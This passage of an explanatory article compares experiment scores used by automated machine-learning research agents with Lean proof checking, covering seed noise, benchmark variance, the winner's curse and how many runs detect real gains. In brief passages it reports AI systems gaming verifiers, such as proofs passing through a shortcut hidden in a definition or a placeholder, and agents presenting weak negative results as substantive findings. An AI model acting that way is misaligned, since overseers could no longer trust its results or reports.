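# Experiment outcomes as noisy verifiers for automated machine learning research

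## How does running an experiment differ from checking a proof?

In automated machine learning research, AI systems do the work of machine learning researchers. They think of a change to a model or its training, write the code, run the experiment, and decide whether to keep the change. A research agent is an AI system that does all of this with little human help. An agent can try hundreds of changes in a few days, and nobody looks closely at each one, so in practice the experiment's score determines which changes stay. The score then serves as a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, in this case a research idea.

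Mathematics already has a very good verifier in the proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. In November 2026, proof checkers accepted an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. If experiments verified machine learning ideas as well as that, research agents could search without supervision and people could trust what they found. Experiments are worse verifiers in several ways, some much easier to fix than others.

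### What a proof checker does

In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a theorem and its proof are both code. These three lines prove that if a = b and b = c, then a = c:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : b = c) : a = c := by
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

The first line is the statement, which introduces three natural numbers, names the two assumptions h1 and h2, and ends with the goal, a = c. The second line uses h1 to rewrite a as b, which leaves b = c to prove. The third line proves this with h2, which is the assumption that b = c. Lean expands these instructions into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. If the last line had been "exact h1", Lean would have rejected the file, because h1 is a = b and the goal at that point is b = c.

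A proof checker's kernel is deliberately small so that people can audit it. They can therefore rely on the checker without having to trust the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

The procedure for checking a proof is the same whatever the proof's length. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. There was no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean source code. Someone reading one line of the code per second, day and night, would need more than six months to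 finish.

Certifying the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis must be correct. Second, the code must compile, and dozens of people reported that it did, each getting the same exported proof file. Third, the theorem at the end must be the intended statement, which two independent tools confirmed by comparing it with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Fourth, several separate proof checkers must accept the exported proof. Nobody has to follow the argument to check these criteria, and a full account in ordinary mathematics did not yet exist when the proof was certified. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working guide dated two days after the release,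 still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

The first and third criteria are there because Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one (*Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

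That particular slip is harmless, since a false statement has no proof and the attempt would fail. The worrying slips produce a statement that is true but easier to prove than the one the author meant. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. In a research swarm that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut hidden in a definition. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny builds seven tiny Lean files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the tricks pass every kernel and can be caught only by reading the definitions.

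How much reading this takes varies a lot. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one short definition that experts had already vetted. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

### The loop a research agent runs

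A research agent starts with a working training program, the baseline, and a measure of the trained model's quality. It proposes a change to the program, trains a model, and keeps the change if the measure improves. Otherwise it reverts the change. It then repeats the process from the latest version it kept. The best-known example is autoresearch, a 630-line script that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. In his setup, each training run takes about five minutes on one graphics processor, and VentureBeat reported 126 experiments in a single night.

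Autoresearch measures validation loss, which is a model's prediction error on data it did not train on, so lower is better. For a language model, this is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the logarithm is base 2 and the average is taken per byte, the unit is bits per byte. A model that typically gives the next byte a probability of one half scores 1 bit per byte.

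The changes can be to almost anything in the code. Many adjust hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training begins, such as the learning rate (how far the model's weights move at each step). Others alter the architecture or the training algorithm.

A training run also depends on chance. The model's weights start at random values and the data arrives in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same program with a different seed ends at a somewhat different loss. So the loss is a function of two things, L(p, s), where p is the program and s is the seed. What a researcher wants to know about a new program p′ is whether it lowers the average over seeds:

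E[L(p′, s)] < E[L(p, s)]

What the simplest loop checks is whether one draw came out lower than another:

L(p′, s₂) < L(p, s₁)

A new program can have a lower validation loss by chance without being better than the old one. The research loop is sometimes said to work because its signal is clean, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the signal "scalar and unambiguous", since validation loss either decreased or did not. That is correct about the measured loss, and it explains why an agent can run all night without asking anyone for a judgment, but a lower measured loss doesn't establish that the program improved. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a system in which teams of agents run this loop in parallel, accounts for this. It measures how much scores vary by chance, and if a gain falls within that range, the agents must confirm it on a second seed before the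 new program replaces the old one.

### Five points of comparison

One difference is repeatability. Anyone who runs the same checker on the same proof gets the same verdict, given enough memory and time. Fixing the random seed makes an experiment roughly repeatable, but only because it repeats the same random choices. Repeating the experiment with a new seed is more informative, but the score changes.

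The two verifiers also make mistakes for different reasons. A false accept is keeping an idea that does not help (or, for a proof checker, passing a wrong proof), and a false reject is discarding an idea that does help. When the statement is right and the proof makes no illegitimate assumptions, a proof checker makes a false accept only if it has a bug. The assumptions are easy to inspect because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an audit that used this check to reject 19 of 44 compiled proofs because those 19 contained a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof.

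Proof checkers do have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) cites two post-mortems on Lean's kernel from August 2026 alone and remarks that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean's developers responded by shipping four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bad proof would now have to get past several independently written programs.

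With an experiment, false accepts need no bug. Suppose a change has no effect on quality whatsoever. If the agent scores the baseline once and the changed program once, on fresh seeds, both numbers come from the same distribution, and the useless change wins half the time. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for science agents that revise themselves, works out a slightly richer case. A candidate faces two validation tasks, and on each of them it improves by luck with probability p and gets worse with the same probability. A rule that keeps any net gain then accepts the useless candidate with probability

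2p − 3p²

which is 28% when p is 0.2. Requiring both tasks to improve cuts this to p², or 4%.

The stricter rule also rejects more useful changes. Under the same formulas, if a change improves each task with probability 0.5 and worsens it with probability 0.1, the lenient rule accepts it 65% of the time and the strict rule only 25%. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing false accepts generally increases false rejects, a trade-off that doesn't arise in proof checking.

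A rejection from either a proof checker or an experiment means less than one might think. If Lean rejects a proof, that counts only against the proof as written, and the theorem may still be true. Sometimes even the proof is valid. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that two older checkers declined the proof because they did not support one construction in it, and that five of its 175,187 modules hit another checker's step limit, then passed once he raised the limit. Refuting a theorem requires proving its negation, which the same checker can verify.

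An experiment cannot refute an idea the way proving a statement's negation refutes the statement. A run that scores worse than the baseline may reflect a bad idea, but it may also reflect a good idea tested with the wrong learning rate, a coding error or an unlucky seed. No single run can show that every way of carrying out the idea would fail. Agents sometimes overlook this limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents tested their hypotheses on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented negative results as substantive findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both submissions.

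One pass through a sound checker settles whether a proof is valid, and further passes only guard against bugs, whereas one experiment gives only a noisy measurement. Averaging n runs reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. A single small experiment already costs roughly as much as checking one of the largest proofs in existence. In Sutherland's log, the fastest checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the entire Riemann proof on 64 processor threads, and a slower one needed about 28 minutes on 80. An autoresearch experiment takes five minutes on one graphics processor, but that is only enough time to train a small model. Researchers often want to know about a model that takes weeks to train, and repeating that run even once may be impractical.

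The last difference is generality. The theorem that Alpöge proved covers all of the infinitely many non-trivial zeros of the zeta function. A training run tests a single configuration of model size, dataset, hyperparameters and seed. Any conclusion about other configurations is extrapolation, though researchers can test it case by case. Gao and colleagues did this with a method that their agents had found for predicting how mutations affect one protein interaction. On that task, the method raised the correlation with measured values from 0.747 to 0.840. They then froze the method and applied it to all 217 datasets in the same benchmark, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. This is stronger evidence of generality than most agent results have, but the average gain was less than half the original, and the result doesn't guarantee an improvement on a new dataset.

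### From exact checks to noisy ones

So far we have compared the best verifier in mathematics with a fairly weak one in machine learning, a five-minute training run. Many machine learning results have better checks than this, and some have much worse ones.

| Result | How one checks it | What remains open after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to a general claim | Compute the one case | Almost nothing |
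| A faster program with identical output | Run both versions on the same inputs, compare the outputs, time them | Inputs nobody tried, other hardware |
| A lower loss at the size that matters | Train both versions and compare | Luck of the seed, other data and settings |
| A lower loss in a small model that stands in for a large one | Train both small versions and extrapolate | All of the above, and whether the gain survives at the larger size |
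| An AI model's opinion that an idea is good | Ask the model | Nearly everything |

The top rows are close to proof checking. If someone claims that a training method always converges on a certain class of problems, one explicit counterexample disproves the claim, no matter how many candidates the agent tried first. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, also belongs here because it accepted only algebraically valid algorithms. A program's speedup can be checked almost as reliably. Timings fluctuate, but the fluctuations hardly matter if the new version takes half as long, and a mismatch in the output is easy to see.

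*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) arranges checks across the sciences on a similar ladder with eight rungs, ordered by whether passing a check guarantees the claim and how hard the check is for an agent to game. Formal proof checkers are on the top rung, executable tests on the second, and an AI model's own judgment on the last. The ladder ranks individual claims, and one system usually makes several. For example, the claim that an equation fitted to data predicts new measurements may sit on a high rung, while the claim that the equation is the true physical law may sit much lower.

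The same split applies to a research agent's reports. The claim "This program reached a lower loss on this data in this run" is about as solid as an executable test can make it, but the same run gives far less support to the claim "This change improves language models." Ding and colleagues warn that the weaker claim tends to gain credibility from the sounder one beside it. This could happen many times in a log of several hundred accepted changes.

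Some research tasks, such as choosing which hypotheses are worth testing or deciding what evidence would answer a question, produce no score to compare. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot do these tasks by optimizing a metric.

### Three sources of error

When an agent reports that a change lowered the loss by some amount, that amount has three parts:

observed gain = gain where it matters + (gain in the test setting − gain where it matters) + noise

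Random variation, the noise term, is the most tractable of the three problems because researchers can average it out over repeated runs and calculate the remaining uncertainty. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, a 2026 system for aerospace control problems, first measures how much the score varies between random seeds. It then credits an improvement only if the gain exceeds that variation by a set margin, and re-runs the best result on new seeds before accepting it.

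Any one run is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, but when an agent tries many changes and keeps the winners, the runs it keeps are disproportionately lucky, so their scores overstate their worth (statisticians call this the winner's curse). This is where experiments differ most from proof checking, because a sound checker rejects every wrong proof no matter how many an agent submits, while an experiment with a false accept rate of 5% would accept about fifty of a thousand useless changes. Besides lucky seeds, selection can also favor changes that suit the quirks of a particular validation set. One user of autoresearch, quoted by VentureBeat, asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the set in this way. Testing on fresh data would expose the problem, but rerunning with new seeds would not, because the quirks stay the same from run to run.

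The term in brackets is the error from measuring the wrong thing, such as a small model instead of a large one, five minutes of training instead of five weeks, or loss instead of performance on the model's intended task. More runs do not reduce this error; they only give a more precise value for the wrong quantity. Proof checkers have this problem too, as the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but someone who knows the subject can read the statement and compare it with what the author meant. The direct way to check whether a small training run is a good substitute for a large one is to do the large run, which the small run was meant to avoid.

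## How much does the result change when the same experiment is repeated?

How much a score changes with a new seed depends on what is trained and how it is tested. In published measurements, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical run lands from the average) ranges from under a tenth of a point to eighteen points, so a single figure for the noise would not be very useful.

### Where the variation comes from

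Some of the variation comes from the random initial weights and data order used in training. Hardware adds a little randomness even when the seed is fixed, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order. The score also depends on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) the researcher picks, since one saved a thousand steps earlier would have scored a bit differently.

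The rest of the variation comes from testing. A benchmark has a finite number of questions, and the model might have scored higher on another set of the same kind. A language model also usually picks each word of its answer at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time.

Suppose a test has n questions, drawn at random from some much larger supply, and the model answers each one K times. Then the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is

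Var(score) = M + (D + F)/n + A/(nK)

- M is the variance of true accuracy between training runs, where true accuracy means accuracy on the whole supply of questions. Initial weights, data order, rounding and the choice of checkpoint all feed into it.
- D measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. A short test may be easy or hard by luck.
- F measures the fit between particular models and particular questions. Two runs can have the same true accuracy and still get different questions right.
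- A measures the variation in repeated answers. If the model gets a question right with probability p, it is the average of p(1 − p), and it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

Adding test questions shrinks every part of the variation in scores except M, the variation between training runs. Sampling more answers shrinks only the part that includes A, the variation between sampled answers. Averaging out M requires retraining the model, which is the expensive step. Retraining doesn't reduce D, the variation from the choice of test questions, but D mostly cancels when two programs are tested on the same questions, because a hard set lowers both scores.

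Validation loss works in much the same way, except that pieces of text replace the questions and no answers are sampled. Validation sets usually contain so much text that M makes up nearly all of the variation.

### Why a one-bit change is enough

The effects of the random choices in training don't add up, so fixing half of them removes little of the variation in results. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when they varied only the initial weights, 0.25 for data order, and 0.23 for the random cropping and flipping of images. When they fixed all of these and let only the hardware library vary, it was still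 0.22, although in one test that library's randomness changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%.

If these four sources contributed independently, varying them all together should give a standard deviation of about 0.47. It gave 0.26.

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would produce this much variation. They changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in one example. The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, when both models scored about 90%, the gap had closed to 0.12 points. But when they repeated the experiment with other weights, the final scores varied almost as much as if every source of randomness had changed.

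Small differences between runs can grow at every training step because each update is computed from the current weights. A gap of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 1 after about 31 doublings, and this classifier trained for tens of thousands of steps. The growth stops once the runs have settled on unrelated solutions, so a larger initial difference doesn't move them further apart. Any one source of randomness therefore produces nearly the full variation, and adding others changes little. Single-layer models are an exception. Their training loss has a single minimum, and runs that start one bit apart stay close together throughout training.

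It is less clear how long this sensitivity lasts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) found that during an early chaotic phase of training, tiny perturbations reliably make identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly as training continues. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, and the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. These results may be compatible, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end of training and measured accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues compared the networks, for instance by the distance between their weights.

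A research agent probably removes very little of the noise by training the baseline and the changed program with the same seed. Almost any change to the program alters the weights by more than one bit, and the two runs then diverge as if they had different seeds.

### Training a language model again

For language models, the cleanest small measurement is in an appendix. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one). Their software was deterministic down to the last bit, so only the initial weights and the data order could vary. They trained five models for each condition:

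| What varied | Standard deviation of validation loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

We can't conclude anything from the differences between these rows, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third. The rows do support the pattern seen in image classifiers, where one source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together.

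The validation set had about 4 million tokens. Even if two models' losses differed by 1 on every token, in random directions, their averages would differ by only about 0.0005. So the 0.008 is mostly a real difference between the trained models, though it is small compared with the loss itself, which is about 3.6.

Whether a standard deviation of 0.008 matters depends on the size of the claimed effect. Kim and colleagues mainly compare training one ever-larger model with averaging the predictions of ever more small models. They estimate that the loss would level off at 3.43 for the single model and 3.34 for the average. That gap is about eleven standard deviations, and although the limits are themselves estimates, they moved by at most 0.02 when the researchers varied the seed. An agent tuning a learning rate usually looks for much smaller gains. Two runs of the same program in this setting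 would differ by about 0.009 on average, so an agent that ran each version once and saw an improvement of 0.01 would have very little evidence that the new version was better.

Benchmark scores are harder to characterize because each benchmark has its own noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and tested them throughout training. This took 23,000 hours of processor time, more than most people would use just to measure noise, so they also tried measuring the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which requires no extra training.

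Checkpoint noise takes little compute to measure and was a good guide to seed noise. Across benchmarks, it accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from initial weights and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. Benchmarks whose scores vary more late in training therefore also tend to have scores that vary more with the seed. But this correlation doesn't mean the two kinds of noise are equal in size, so an agent that used checkpoint noise as its margin of error would still need a few repeated runs to calibrate it.

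Checkpoint noise alone can be large enough to matter. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues also measured this noise in larger models. The table gives the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints as a percentage of the average score.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
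|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 25.1% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| Minerva MATH 500 (harder mathematics) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 8.9% |

The mathematics and programming rows are worst for the smallest model, at least partly because it solves so few problems that a handful of lucky answers makes up a large share of its score. Some of the variation may also be real improvement, since these checkpoints span 30,000 training steps. Either way, a researcher who tests ideas on a small model gets far noisier results on mathematics than on questions about everyday situations.

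Adding questions to a benchmark reduces noise only up to a point, as one would expect if part of the noise doesn't depend on the number of questions. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to write a benchmark of about 30,000 questions, roughly twice the size of the next largest they studied. It still had more checkpoint noise than a sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions. For some benchmarks, adding questions beyond the first thousand brought diminishing returns.

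A standard deviation can also hide an occasional run that goes badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) collects 50 complete training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most of the models improved at the same stages of training and finished with similar accuracy. But two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with much lower accuracy than the rest.

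If a program fails one time in five, three runs will show no failures about half the time. It is worse for an agent if its only baseline run is a failure, because nearly any change will then look like an improvement. The agent also can't easily spot such a run early. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify the bad runs from statistics of their weights, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably.

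Even the well-behaved runs differed in which questions they got right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the answers from two seeds scored only about 0.5. This is the F in the formula, and it matters for interpreting the variation in accuracy.

### Testing the same model again

Much of the noise in reported results comes from testing finished models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested each of nine models 20 times on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. One set, the 2024 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

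Scores varied much more between seeds on a short test than on a long one. In one standardized evaluation, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model averaged 84.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three seeds. The difference is partly because MATH500 is easy for this model, so there are fewer questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

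Many published improvements were no larger than this noise. Open-RS is a family of models made by training the DeepSeek model further, and its developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested one of these models on AIME 2024, it averaged 28.9%, against 28.7% for the model it started from. DeepScaleR, which was also trained from the DeepSeek model, still showed an improvement when retested, averaging 37.0%.

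One recommendation for a test as small as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, is to average at least ten repetitions. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but not the effect of which questions the test contains, because every run uses the same 30. A 7-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek model averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025. The later test may be harder, but repeating the 2024 test more times would not have revealed the gap.

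Results also vary with hardware. The same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. The formula doesn't cover a shift that affects every test on one machine, so an agent should at least test the baseline and the changed program on the same hardware.

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to fix software and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public code repositories. They gathered results from 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. The standard deviations across seeds were mostly between 0.5 and 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. Papers in this field typically report improvements of only 1 to 3 points.

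Changing the random seed was enough to reverse conclusions. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues tested how much of an overlong training example should fit within the model's limit. Training on examples of which 95% fit gave better results with two seeds, but with the third it scored 2.2 points worse than training on examples of which 92% fit.

These figures may well underestimate the total noise. Shen and colleagues report similar standard deviations for models that other organizations had released, such as 1.3 points for GLM-4.5-Air. They didn't retrain those models, so the seeds there must vary only the test. If the same is true for the models they trained themselves, the 1.2 points don't include M. Test noise alone could plausibly produce a figure of that size, since chance in the model's answers can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points on 500 problems. On a subset of just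 44 problems, one of their models had a standard deviation of 6.95.

### Are lucky runs really better?

When training with a new seed gives a higher score, the new model may be better, or it may be equally good and happen to suit the test set. Jordan (2023) argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that the second explanation is nearly always the right one for standard image classifiers.

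In one study, a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. With the longest training, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. The 10,000 test images were then split into two halves. If some runs were better than others, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

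The explanation is that the errors are almost independent, so a run that gets one image right is no more likely than usual to get another right. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Each run is then like a series of tosses of biased coins, one per image. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance of accuracy on n images is

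(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Real differences between models therefore account for a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, which is √(0.149² − 0.145²). In the earlier formula, nearly all the variation comes from F rather than M.

Summers and Dinneen's results fit this account. Pairs of their models disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images. If those disagreements were independent, they could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.23 points, about what the two researchers measured.

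Jordan's finding changes the remedy for noise. A score that is 0.3 points higher because the model happened to suit the particular test examples misleads an agent just as much as one that is higher because the training run happened to produce a better model. But a larger test set would shrink the first kind of noise without any further training. Retraining a model twenty times and keeping the best copy is wasted effort, at least with classifiers like these.

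Jordan reports several exceptions to this finding. With 4 passes through the training data instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, whereas independent errors would give 0.22, so most of that variation was real. The same was true when training was unstable, as with a large version of the language model BERT, and when the test data differed in kind from the training data. The first exception is worrying because research agents often rely on short training runs. Kim and colleagues' loss measurements are also a different case, because a validation set of 4 million tokens leaves little room for a run to fit it better by luck.

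### When the variation is small enough to ignore

Run-to-run variation is harmless when it is much smaller than the gain in question, but for the same model it can be negligible on one task and large on another. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on 13 tasks (that is, trained it further on each one), with five seeds per task. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the standard deviation was 0.07 points, small enough to ignore when claiming a one-point gain. The standard deviation was 18.2 points on one version of RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

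The average score on that version of RTE was 69.6%. That average and the standard deviation would be consistent with three runs scoring in the mid-80s and two learning nothing and scoring near chance. If so, the standard deviation reflects how often training fails more than how much a normal run varies. The amount of training data was only weakly related to the variation.

Results can vary just as much with newer and much larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models with more than 20 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, and its average scores on a 1,000-question test of mathematics, commonsense and logic were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The models answered the same questions and always gave their most probable answer, so neither a change of test nor random sampling of answers can explain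 the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. The largest effect of data or training method that the two researchers had measured was 6.3 points.

Most of the drop came from logic, where the low run scored 35.6 and the other two scored 56.2 and 54.0. The low run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. In another comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had started to label them "unknown". A fairly narrow change in how a model responds can therefore move its average by several points. The training was meant to make the model reason in Greek, and all three runs did so almost entirely, so a measure of language would have varied little between them.

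Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran this check only after they had spent several weeks trying to explain why their scores were not improving and had built five more training datasets to fix the problem.

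## How many runs does it take to tell a real improvement from luck?

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the gain gets smaller relative to the run-to-run variation. An agent can detect a gain of twice a single run's standard deviation with about a dozen runs in total, but it needs more than a hundred to detect a gain of half the standard deviation.

### Comparing two averages

Suppose an agent trains the baseline n times and the changed program n times, with a new seed each time. Each run's loss varies around its program's true average with standard deviation σ, and the true gain, the difference between the two averages, is δ. Averaging n runs reduces the standard deviation to σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation, called its standard error, of

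SE = σ√(2/n)

Even a useless change will usually show some difference, so the agent needs a threshold. If it counts only differences larger than 1.96 standard errors, a useless change will cross the threshold 5% of the time, looking better in half of those cases and worse in the other half. This is a two-sided 5% test, and 1.96 is its z_α.

The threshold also makes the agent miss some real gains. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a gain of a given size when the gain is real. For 80% power, the true gain has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average. This 0.84 is z_β. Together the two requirements give

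δ = (z_α + z_β) σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives the number of runs for each program:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. The table uses σ = 0.008, which is close to what Kim and colleagues measured for small language models.

| True gain in loss | Gain divided by σ | Runs per program, by the formula | Runs per program, by a t-test |
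|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.008 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.004 | 0.5 | 63 | 64 |

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small, because it assumes σ is known. An agent that estimates σ from the same few runs will sometimes underestimate it, so the t-test uses a higher threshold. With four runs per program, the threshold is 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the power to detect a gain of 2σ is about 65% instead of 80%.

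The last row comes to 128 runs for a single idea. At five minutes each, as in autoresearch, these runs would take almost eleven hours. In that time, the agent could have tried 127 other ideas once each.

### Most accepted changes can still be useless

The share of accepted changes that are real improvements depends on both the significance threshold and the base rate, which is the fraction of tested ideas that were good. A 5% threshold therefore doesn't mean that 95% of accepted changes are real.

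Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 50 (5%) give a true gain of σ and the other 950 do nothing. The simplest agent runs the baseline and the changed program once each and keeps the change if it scores better. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, so a true gain of σ is 0.71 of those standard deviations, and a real improvement scores better than the baseline 76% of the time. A useless change does so half the time. The agent therefore keeps 38 real improvements and 475 useless changes, so about 7% of the changes it keeps are real improvements.

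Now let the agent accept only differences above 1.645 standard errors, which is a one-sided 5% test (only improvements count). About 48 of the 950 useless changes pass, however many runs the agent uses. The number of real improvements that pass depends on power, which for a gain of σ is

power = Φ(√(n/2) − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. With one run per program the power is 17%, so about 9 real improvements join the 48 useless changes and 15% of the accepted changes are real. Five runs per program raise the power to 47% and the real share to 33%. With twenty runs the power is 94%, and half of the accepted changes are real.

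The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Acceptance rule | Real share if 1% of ideas work | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better in one run | 2% | 7% | 28% |
| 5% threshold, 1 run per program | 3% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% threshold, 5 runs | 9% | 33% | 70% |
| 5% threshold, 20 runs | 16% | 50% | 82% |

Using more than twenty runs per program gains almost nothing at this threshold, because even an agent that found all 50 real improvements would also accept 48 useless changes. Tightening the threshold helps more. With twenty runs per program and a 1% threshold, 81% of accepted changes are real improvements, and the agent still finds 40 of the 50. A 0.1% threshold raises the share to 97%, but the agent then finds only 26.

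Nobody knows the base rate for research agents in general. One rough figure comes from the modded-nanogpt speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. A student posting as djdumpling (2026) reports in *modded nanoGPT WR* that they and two classmates tried "a couple dozen" branches of the code, each testing a different idea, and set one record. That would be about 4%, though some of the rejected ideas may have had real effects too small to detect. The contest's list of records can't provide a better estimate because it omits failed ideas, as METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out.

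The example also simplifies reality by leaving out harmful changes, which pass less often than useless ones. With one run per program, a change that makes the loss worse by σ would still win the comparison 24% of the time, but it would pass the 5% threshold less than 1% of the time.

### Accepted gains are too large and sometimes backwards

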